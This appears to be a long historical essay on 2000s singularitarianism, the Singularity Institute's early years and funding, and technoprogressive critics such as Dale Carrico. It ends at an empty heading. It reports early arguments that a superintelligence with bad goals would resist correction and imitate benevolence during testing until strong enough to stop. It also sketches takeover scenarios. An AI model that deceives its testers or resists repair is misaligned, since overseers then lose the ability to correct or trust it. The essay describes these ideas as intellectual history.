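# Early technoprogressive critics of singularitarianism and the later split between AI ethics and AI safety

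## Singularitarians and technoprogressives in the 2000s

Singularitarianism is the view that superintelligence is likely to come and that people should act now to make it turn out well. A superintelligence is a machine intellect far more capable than the best humans at nearly all kinds of thinking. Singularitarianism became a movement on internet mailing lists around 2000, and its adherents thought preparing for superintelligence was the most important task in the world. Some of their sharpest critics came from the political left, and several of these critics were themselves enthusiasts for new technology. They objected that the talk of superintelligence was hype, served elites, and drew attention away from harms already happening.

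A similar disagreement now separates two much larger research and advocacy communities. AI ethics focuses on the harms of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power, and its members tend to start from the people those systems already affect. AI safety focuses on preventing loss of control and catastrophe from increasingly capable AI, and its members tend to start from what the next generation or two of systems might be able to do.

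The resemblance raises three questions. What did the two sides argue in the 2000s? Did the early critics anticipate the later split, help cause it, or neither? How sound do their objections seem at the end of 2026, when AI systems do things that neither side could cite in 2007?

### From "singularity" to "singularitarian"

The word "singularity" entered this debate through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He reasoned that technological progress would speed up once something smarter than a human drove it, and that this progress could produce something smarter still in even less time. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI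 improves itself so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. Vinge thought it might also come about through computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or improvements to the brain itself.

Vinge credited two forerunners. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which an ultraintelligent machine designs better machines and leaves human intellect far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge questioned that condition, arguing that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also expected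 that, before such machines arrived, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work and leave the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, a worry his left-wing critics would have recognised.

He was fairly careful about dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

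The Extropians were the first organised audience for Vinge's idea. They were a circle of transhumanists, people who hold that humanity should use technology to extend lifespan, intelligence and other capacities beyond present limits. Their magazine, *Extropy*, promoted libertarian politics from its first issue in 1988, and their email list began in 1991. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history by the sociologist James Hughes, the list and its offshoots drew thousands of subscribers, most of whom had never met another Extropian. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found that the group's interests included Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, cryonics and comic books, and that members had a special handshake.

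Some Extropians criticized the idea of the singularity before left-wing critics did. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about it ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument then moved to the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

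Yudkowsky turned the idea into a movement. In April 1999 he used the Extropians' list to announce a separate list for Singularitarians (1999), and he approved each subscription himself. Mark Plus, an Extropian, had coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. By his own account on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Yudkowsky asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. On 1 January 2000, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed the definition to people who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it. On the same day he announced *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a strategy based on open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010 if work started soon.

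In two of the four principles that he counted as part of the definition, he seems to anticipate the charges of religion and elitism that critics later made. Under "Ultratechnology" he insisted that the singularity was a natural event with technological causes, and asked anyone who identified it with a religious apocalypse to keep quiet about it. Under "Globalism" he excluded anyone who hoped to be the first to have their mind copied into a computer and to leave everyone else behind. A Singularitarian had to want an event for the whole human race and be willing to share its fate. It is less clear that he answered the charges. Later in the same document he held out "the true Utopia" and endless life for every human being, and although he cautioned that this might prove unattainable, a reader could reasonably find it religious. He also said little about politics when explaining why he expected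 the benefits to reach everyone. He thought forces of that size would not distinguish between individual humans.

The meaning of "singularity" also shifted. Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter he had written to a programmers' magazine, protesting that people now used the word for any rush of technological change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it in roughly that way in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". By 2007 Yudkowsky was dividing believers into three schools. Vinge's followers held that nobody can predict what happens after greater minds arrive. Kurzweil's held that information technology accelerates along predictable curves until people merge with it. Good's held that a self-improving machine would advance far beyond human ability. These differences matter for judging the critics, because an objection that refutes Kurzweil's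 curves can leave Good's argument unaffected.

### A very small institute

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to its tax forms, as quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the singularitarians' name for a superintelligence built to care about human welfare. Yudkowsky (2001), in a glossary for the Extropians' list, described it as an AI that is "broadly speaking, one of the good guys". The founders meant to build this AI themselves, and in 2001 they started on a new programming language for it, which they abandoned in 2003. From 2007 the institute's stated purpose also included supporting a wider research community, and by 2010 the emphasis had moved to theory and to improving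 humanity's odds of survival. In 2013 the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The Singularity Institute had very little money. A prospective donor who reviewed its tax filings for *SIAI: An Examination* (2011) found a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Its finances improved when Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations over the winter of 2005 to 2006 and joined the board of advisers. In 2007 most of the donations came from three men: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The prospective donor had expected a broad base of small gifts and admitted to having been badly wrong, but decided to donate anyway.

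The Institute was still small at the end of the decade. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the Institute in February 2011, when it had four full-time employees on salaries between $36,000 and $80,000 and annual costs of about $500,000. Its income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between a third and a half. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000.

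Critics were therefore right that the movement depended on very rich men for money, but this does not show that those men set the research agenda. The sums were also those of a small charity, and the Institute had few rivals. In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype and a supporter of the Institute, told GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky that he knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups of its kind, depending on how one counted. The edited record by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) also includes comments from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague concepts that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened. Amodei took the danger seriously enough to discuss it at length but still thought the Institute's framework might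 be completely off. People well outside the political left could hold this view too.

### The technoprogressives

A technoprogressive holds that technology can liberate people if they govern it democratically and share its costs and benefits fairly. Dale Carrico, then a doctoral candidate in rhetoric at Berkeley, was among the first to state the idea carefully. *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (Carrico, 2004) contrasted "tech-progressivism" with bioconservatism, the wish to protect human nature from genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification. Carrico wanted these terms to replace the cruder pair "transhumanist" and "luddite", which he thought revealed nothing about a person's views on issues such as cloning or automation. By June 2005 he was using the word "technoprogressive" on his blog, *Amor Mundi*, and *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (Carrico, 2005) linked it to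 support for peer-to-peer networks and for informed, consensual modification of one's own body and mind.

The man who became the singularitarians' most persistent critic was open to rejuvenation medicine and even to molecular manufacturing. But he observed that humanity has had the technical means to end poverty and illiteracy since the eighteenth century and has lacked the political will, which gave him reason to doubt that a more intelligent machine would solve these problems.

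The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded in 2004, was the institutional home for these views. Bostrom later became the best-known academic advocate of taking superintelligence seriously as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Hughes ran the IEET and moved it towards social democracy. IEET's *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) still called its orientation technoprogressive, on the ground that technologies must be safe and equitably distributed.

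The fullest joint statement of the technoprogressive position came late. In November 2014 a caucus at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Paris, agreed on the *Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014). Hughes had drafted it with Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of the London Futurists and members of the French transhumanist association. They called the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and held that emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy. They proposed alliances with labour organisations and with the movements for reproductive rights, disability rights, drug law reform and digital rights. Because they expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, they asked for a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for everyone. The declaration mentions AI as a threat to employment and does not mention superintelligence.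 Yet they also promised to join the movements working to reduce existential risks. The organisers of TransVision 2017, in Brussels, announced that transhumanists from twenty countries had recommitted themselves to the declaration.

### One small world

The two camps overlapped. Carrico was an IEET fellow from 2004 to 2008, which made him a colleague of sorts to Bostrom. Hughes interviewed Carrico for IEET's two-part broadcast *Technoprogressives* (2005). Two months later, IEET's *The Third Axis* (2005) named both men as leaders of the organisation and as "Democratic Transhumanists", a label Carrico later dropped. The Singularity Institute sponsored the transhumanists' annual conference in 2004 and 2005.

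They also read and answered one another. When Hughes wrote in 2002 that most Extropians' belief in the singularity was a form of "millennial apocalyptic", Yudkowsky (2002) objected on the Extropians' mailing list that the phrase was prejudicial. In a blog post, Carrico (2009), by then outside the IEET, quoted Hughes on a "millennialist Singularitarian subculture" and said he sympathised with Hughes's personal position. Much of the blog argument in these years was personally abusive, though its substance did not depend on the abuse.

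The overlap was visible in September 2007, when about 600 people came to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco for the Singularity Institute's second annual Singularity Summit. Ronald Bailey (2007) covered it for the libertarian magazine *Reason* in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, describing Kurzweil speaking by video link and Yudkowsky asking what values the ancient Greeks would have built into an AI. Hughes, speaking for the IEET, cited the Storm worm, malicious software that had infected over 50 million computers and attacked those who tried to stop it, as an early indication of what a rogue AI on the internet might do. If such systems were that dangerous, he suggested, perhaps the world should treat them like nuclear weapons and let only governments own them. Bailey also took the danger seriously but opposed government control. He thought governments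 were themselves untrustworthy, doubted that anyone could stop covert projects, and concluded that readers should hope the Singularity Institute built a friendly AI first.

### What AI could do in 2007

The systems that the speakers presented were far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do rather than one narrow task. Sam Adams of IBM described Joshua Blue, a project that aimed to match the abilities of a three-year-old and had produced a program able to learn about itself and its virtual surroundings. Ben Goertzel, who had become the Singularity Institute's director of research that year, was working on virtual babies and pets for the online world *Second Life*. A company called Artificial Development was building a simulation of the human cortex. The impressive systems were narrow. Chess programs had been beating almost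 all humans since before Vinge's paper, and Google could search tens of billions of pages in a fraction of a second. As late as 2011, Karnofsky was suggesting that the Institute could prove it understood something about AI by releasing speech recognition or translation products.

Peter Voss, founder of the company Adaptive A.I., told the audience that human-made minds would almost certainly arrive in under ten years and quite likely in under five. Kurzweil predicted they would arrive before 2030. A listener who knew that Yudkowsky's plan had once aimed at 2010, and who had just heard about the virtual pets, had good reason to doubt these dates. Doubting the dates is a much weaker position than doubting that superintelligence could ever come or that anyone should prepare for it, and the evidence available in 2007 gave far less support for those stronger doubts.

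Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, offered a caution that weekend for both camps. He doubted that progress was accelerating in general, since world output per year had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent for a century and life expectancy showed no acceleration either. But he also recalled that within twenty years Google had overtaken a library that Arthur C. Clarke, in a 1986 novel, had set 1,500 years in the future. Clarke's library held a few billion pages, and one user at a time could search it and wait tens of seconds for an answer.

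## The case for putting superintelligence first

The singularitarians' main argument did not depend on the dates that speakers offered in San Francisco. It needed only a reasonable chance that superintelligence would come at some point, along with several other claims that its advocates defended in different places over about a decade. Put together, the claims run roughly like this:

1. People can build a machine with human-level intelligence, and eventually they will unless something stops them.
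2. A machine that is good at designing AI could set off rapid self-improvement, ending in superintelligence.
3. Great capability does not bring benevolence with it.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do damage that nobody can undo.
5. Very few people are working on this, and more work now would improve the odds.
6. People who might live in the future matter morally, and there could be enormous numbers of them.

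If all of this is right, extra effort to make superintelligence safe is worth a great deal, perhaps more than anything else the same people could do.

The last premise is ethical and the others are empirical, although the one about benevolence is partly about what "intelligence" means. A critic can therefore accept every prediction about machines but reject the conclusion by giving less weight to people who do not yet exist, or share the singularitarians' ethics but think their predictions are wrong.

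### The intelligence explosion

The worry is almost as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quoted Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described how this could happen through an intelligence explosion, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good was hopeful about this and thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

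The most careful version came from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had first seen the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He presented his argument at the 2009 Singularity Summit, published it in 2010 as *The Singularity*, and later restated it in a reply to 26 commentaries. He used "AI" for human-level intelligence, "AI+" for anything greater, and "AI++" for a machine as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He acknowledged that "defeaters" could prevent this, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine.

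For human-level AI he relied mainly on brain emulation, copying a brain's workings in a computer. He guessed that this might take one century for the cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates", but they show how little his case depended on AI arriving soon. To get from AI to AI+, he argued that people can usually extend a method that works, at least a little. To get to AI++, he assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

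The argument depends most on that last assumption. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink with each generation and approach a limit. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never passes 20. More generally, if the first gain is *a* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total approaches *a*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required every step to exceed some minimum size. That makes the argument valid, but its premise is now that each generation of machines could take a step that big, and nobody in 2010 had measurements that could settle whether this was true.

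The Singularity Institute conceded part of this. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that each improvement makes AI better at AI research, but that researchers may use up the easy improvements first. They still expected a fast transition because they thought the bottleneck was software. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. Advocates later called this a "computing overhang", and *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) lists it beside self-improvement as a reason to expect a sudden change. Advocates also saw no reason to treat human intelligence as a ceiling, since they regarded humans as merely the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest.

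Academics were divided. By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries endorsed a singularity as likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. He complained that four of those seven never engaged with his premises.

### Capability without benevolence

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that being able to do something does not give a machine a motive to do it. He compared the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise or kind to predicting a future full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. He found the same gap between ability and motive in optimistic forecasts that AI will cure diseases and in pessimistic ones that it will wipe out humanity. He added that humans occupy a tiny corner of the space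 of possible minds, and that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

Bostrom (2012) later named this idea the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2006) had earlier allowed, in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, that a superintelligence might surpass humans in moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking, but held that its designers would determine its motives. On this view, a machine could understand human morality and still not act on it.

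Orthogonality establishes only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. To argue that such a machine was a serious danger, the singularitarians added a claim about resources. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans, and dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction. Human survival takes energy and materials, which a superintelligence could put to other uses in pursuit of almost any goal. How likely this is depends on how well its builders choose its goals, and advocates of Friendly AI hoped to help them choose better.

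### Getting the goals right first

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for both a field of research and the machine it was meant to produce. The field's standards were strict from the start. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) ruled out any method that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a method would fail once the machine improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force. He considered a sceptic's scenario in which an AI, told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Everybody who hears that story knows the machine has done something unfriendly, and Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI that would fully understand that judgement too.

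One reason to get the machine's goals right before it became powerful, instead of correcting problems as they appeared, was that an agent tends to protect the goals it already has. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most AI systems to treat changes to their own goals in the same way. A machine with good goals could therefore rewrite itself many times and stay Friendly, but a machine with bad goals would resist repair. It might also imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop, because its makers would shut it down if they knew its real goals, so good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence of good goals.

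They hoped to get better evidence by inspecting the machine's design. Nobody could prove that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would win, but an engineer could inspect it and confirm that it searched for winning positions. Chip designers used computer-checked proofs to verify processors with 155 million transistors, and Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might verify changes to its own code in a similar way. This plan assumes that an engineer can find and read the machine's goals. Yudkowsky warned that researchers might instead accumulate algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole system, and believe without good reason that the result was friendly.

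Another problem was choosing the goals. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the code does not do what its author thinks, from philosophical failure, in which the author succeeds in building the wrong thing. He cited as an example of technical failure a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin to train machines to recognise human happiness and to reward them for it. Yudkowsky thought a very powerful machine might respond by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. The technical correction may be fair, but a machine can pursue a badly chosen reward in any framework.

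In response to the risk of philosophical failure, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a Friendly AI should serve what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought better, rather than follow a written list of values. He gave the example of a person who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The person chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense they want B. A fixed list would also freeze the morality of its time. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an AI built in 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

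The alternative was to avoid building such machines, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested global restrictions in 2000. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that AI's benefits could be as large as its dangers, and that these benefits and the competitive advantage from AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

### One chance, and few people working on it

People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. In *Existential risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that ordinary risk management does not work for existential risks, partly because some accidents would leave nobody to learn from them.

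Not every transhumanist believed that AI belonged in this category. Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity* reproduces an exchange in which Kyle Munkittrick argued that a rogue AI would have no hands, might be stuck on a closed network, and would destroy its own power supply if it launched the world's nuclear weapons. He also argued that even a brilliant machine could not restructure the economy overnight. One commenter replied that companies already remove human labour from factories wherever they can get away with it. Munkittrick's objection is a good one against a catastrophe within days, but it is weaker against a machine that cooperates with people for years while they connect it to more and more of the economy.

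The claim of neglect was easy to support. The encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* notes that scholars had studied human extinction less systematically than the life habits of the dung fly. Yudkowsky reported that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on catastrophic risk from AI to cite. He also described the researchers, grantmakers and philanthropists dealing with existential risks of any kind as a tiny group.

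A neglected problem is worth working on only if the work would help. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. They therefore favoured early projects whose benefits would compound, such as seeding research programmes that others could carry on, and said their institute was too small to do all the research itself. Chalmers was unsure whether thinking about the problem would improve the outcome, but argued that nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of thinking. His request was modest and did not require any unusual ethics. If there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, he wanted at least a hundred people thinking about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

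### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

The case for making superintelligence the world's first priority needs an ethical premise, which Bostrom quantified in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper first argues that delay wastes energy from stars that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. To estimate how many lives, Bostrom considered the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and made one calculation for minds running on computers and a more cautious one for biological humans. A computer built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds.

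| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last row follows if each life lasts about a century, or roughly 3 billion seconds. The figure for simulated minds comes to about 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounds up. Even on the cautious estimate, every second of delay prevents more than ten trillion lives.

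Bostrom's main point is that a utilitarian should always put safety before speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could hardly change the date of space settlement by more than decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable throughout, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of the total value. Raising the chance that this future happens at all by one percentage point gains the same amount. Since the future may last longer than a billion years, Bostrom could say that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of *over* ten million years.

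On the same figures, reducing existential risk outweighs relieving present suffering. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so 10²³ biological humans per century makes 10³⁰ lives. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value of 10²² lives, more than a trillion times the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. By this calculation, a donor who saved all six billion with certainty would do less good than one who lowered the risk by one part in 10²⁰. Critics later attacked this sort of multiplication.

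The sum depends on counting each person's welfare equally, however many people there are, and on counting future lives about as much as present ones. Bostrom thought his conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, but whether it does depends heavily on the kind of discounting. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, 10²³ people living 5,000 years from now would count for about as much as 25 people today.

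Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway, and who see no loss if potential people are never born. For them, extinction is bad because it would cut about six billion lives short by an average of 40 years. Each percentage point of extinction risk is then equivalent to 60 million such deaths. Bostrom put this harm in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, and said that someone with this view would have no easy answer about which problem to work on. But he also suggested that there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive would survive to enjoy the settled universe, through life extension or a singularity. That chance would give even people with this view an enormous stake in the outcome, but also a reason to hurry, since anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives would miss the benefits.

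Some readers simplified Bostrom's argument. In *Astronomical Waste*, on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) summarised Bostrom's paper as showing that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction, on most reasonable ethical systems that are not wholly selfish or very parochial. Bostrom had been more careful, writing that mixed ethical views might or might not support that conclusion. He also did not rank AI above other dangers in that paper. The maxim "Minimize existential risk!" is therefore a reason for donors to worry about superintelligence only if the claims about machines are also right.

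### How fast, and built by whom?

People in the singularitarians' circle disagreed about those claims. In late 2008 Hanson, the economist who had organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge, debated Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s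 and dispersed without coming to dominate any industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception. He expected leaks of information and shared standards to keep any one competitor from getting too far ahead.

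Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, and that an AI that rewrites its own intelligence would be more like the brain. There are very few historical cases of either kind, so the examples could not settle the matter, and he and Hanson each had reason to think the other had chosen the wrong comparison.

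What a donor should fund depends on whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right. If Yudkowsky was right, a single machine's goals might determine everything that followed, and a small institute that worked out how to set those goals could matter enormously. If Hanson was right, there would probably be many machines and many builders, with more time to notice mistakes, and much would depend on competition, law and information sharing.

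Hanson and Yudkowsky also misunderstood each other's fears. Hanson had used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than every other could still be Friendly, as long as it did not kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded his post.

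## Dale Carrico's critique of faith in transcendent technology

Dale Carrico, the technoprogressive rhetorician from Berkeley, asked why people found the idea of superintelligence so gripping and how talking about it affected politics. He mostly refused to join Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about how fast machines would improve. He objected to what he called "superlative technology discourse", meaning talk that attaches quasi-religious promises of superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance to technology. He worked out much of his case on his blog in September and October 2007, in long comment threads with several opponents. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) restated it for a philosophy journal.

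### Technology with the politics left out

In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), Carrico objected to treating technology as though it developed by itself, and to giving it a "sublime significance" of the kind people more often look for in religion. He did not use "superlative" to mean "very large", and he wrote that few people would deny that technology was bringing sweeping change.

Carrico started from the premise that technology in general does not exist. There are only particular tools and techniques, and at any moment some are improving quickly, some have stalled and some are failing. He therefore thought it absurd to say that technology as a whole is accelerating. He also thought that saying so hides the people who pay for the research, regulate the product, maintain it and live with the side effects, and these are rarely all the same people.

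He made a similar point about progress, which is always towards some end. Drugs and surgery may improve an athlete's performance, but few people want to be athletes, nobody remains one for life, and the training takes years that could have gone to something else. Simply calling the result "enhancement" treats a disputed question as settled.

Carrico found the same habit in forecasts of superintelligence. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many futurists, he said, cited it as if it guaranteed human-level AI and then superhuman AI, however poor their understanding of intelligence. He replied that if their understanding is wrong, faster chips are no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses. This is a reasonable objection to Kurzweil's extrapolations, but a much weaker one to Chalmers's case,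 since copying a brain might not require a theory of intelligence.

### Three attributes of God

Carrico used theology to explain why people believe that technology is carrying them somewhere wonderful or terrible. *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) matches three attributes of God with three technological promises, and each promise with the ordinary human work that he thought it displaced. The last column of the table gives the practical questions from his 2013 essay.

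| Attribute of God | Technological promise | What it displaces | Practical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge | Network security, user-friendly software |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare | Medical research, access to healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth | Administration of public welfare |

Warranted knowledge means beliefs tested by the standards appropriate to their subject. Consensual healthcare is medicine that informed people freely choose, including unusual changes to their own bodies. Commonwealth covers public investment and shared work on common problems.

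In Carrico's account, each promise gets its emotional pull from the old idea of God, while whatever practical sense it has comes from ordinary work. Longer lives, for example, would depend on medical research, and healthcare policy would determine who got them. Someone who talks about defeating death can enjoy the excitement without thinking about the research or the policy.

Carrico also thought the promises inherited a confusion from theology. Theologians have never comfortably explained how a God who knows everything in advance can be free to do anything, or why a God who is also good permits so much suffering. He compared superlative talk to a child's picture of God as an old man with a long beard, which makes something unimaginable seem easy to imagine.

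The matches are fairly loose. Anne Corwin, who wrote about longevity and had come to call herself a transhumanist, pointed out in a comment on *A Superlative Schema* (2007), the blog version of the piece, that a person who can live for a very long time can still be crushed by a truck, and so is far from omnipotent. Carrico replied that he was offering "correlations, definitely not perfect parallelisms", and that a very long life stands in for omnipotence in people's feelings. By 2013 he was calling the second promise "supercapacitation", which is closer to omnipotence.

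The first row has a more serious problem. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person without knowing everything, so the paradoxes of omniscience give no reason to think such a machine is impossible. Carrico sometimes wrote as if they did. He said that superlative outcomes were "not achievable at all" because they aim at the transcendental, but this is true only by his own definition. His scheme may explain why the promises appeal to people, but it isn't evidence about whether the machines will exist.

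### Effects in the present

Carrico thought superlative talk was already doing harm and would continue to do so whether or not anyone ever built a superintelligence. In the September thread he wrote that stories about one great coming event make complicated situations look simple, that promises of abundance encourage wasteful consumption, and that warnings of catastrophe make people readier to accept military power. He also wrote that people who believe they alone can see the future start to doubt that everyone else should have a say in it. In a later post he added that if technology is always racing ahead, there never seems to be time to consult the people it affects.

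Carrico believed that all this favoured the corporations, armed forces and wealthy people who already had power. They did not need to believe in superintelligence to benefit from the habits of thought that came with that belief.

This was also why he wrote so much about a few small groups. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he argued that powerful people could easily borrow the groups' ideas in diluted form. He added that extreme views can make ordinary ones easier to understand. A student of free-market policy can learn a lot from Ayn Rand, even though few of the officials who carry it out would quote her. Similarly, he thought the singularitarians displayed in pure form the attitudes that consultants, advertisers and development agencies held more mildly.

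Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute took the charge of being anti-democratic personally. Carrico replied that he accepted Anissimov's word that he was a democrat, but that a way of talking can weaken democracy even when the speaker supports it. Anissimov then asked what right Carrico would have to object if a majority voted to fund AGI research. Carrico said he would have any citizen's right to accept the result and keep arguing against it.

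Carrico drew his alternative partly from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that science alone cannot settle what scientific discoveries mean for human life, and that scientists have to join that discussion as citizens, in ordinary language. He concluded that scientists and teachers must explain new technologies well enough for the people who bear the risks to weigh them. He also supported a basic income, in part because it would give people time for this kind of work.

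Carrico had little evidence that faith in transcendent technology did harm. In his best example, from 2013, he said that US senators had quoted futurologists on rising lifespans to justify a higher retirement age, although working people who reached retirement were not gaining years nearly as fast as the senators claimed. In 2007 he had no comparable example for belief in superintelligence and relied on an analogy with free-market doctrine, which in his view had begun as the creed of an unpopular minority and had come to dominate the world.

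The claim that superlative talk does harm whatever the future holds is plausible for only some of the harms. If people come to think that an outcome is inevitable, they may stop trying to influence it, which is bad even if the outcome arrives. But Carrico also complained that superlative talk drew money and attention away from more urgent needs. Nobody can judge whether those needs were more urgent than superintelligence without asking how likely superintelligence was and how soon it might come.

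### What Carrico did not claim

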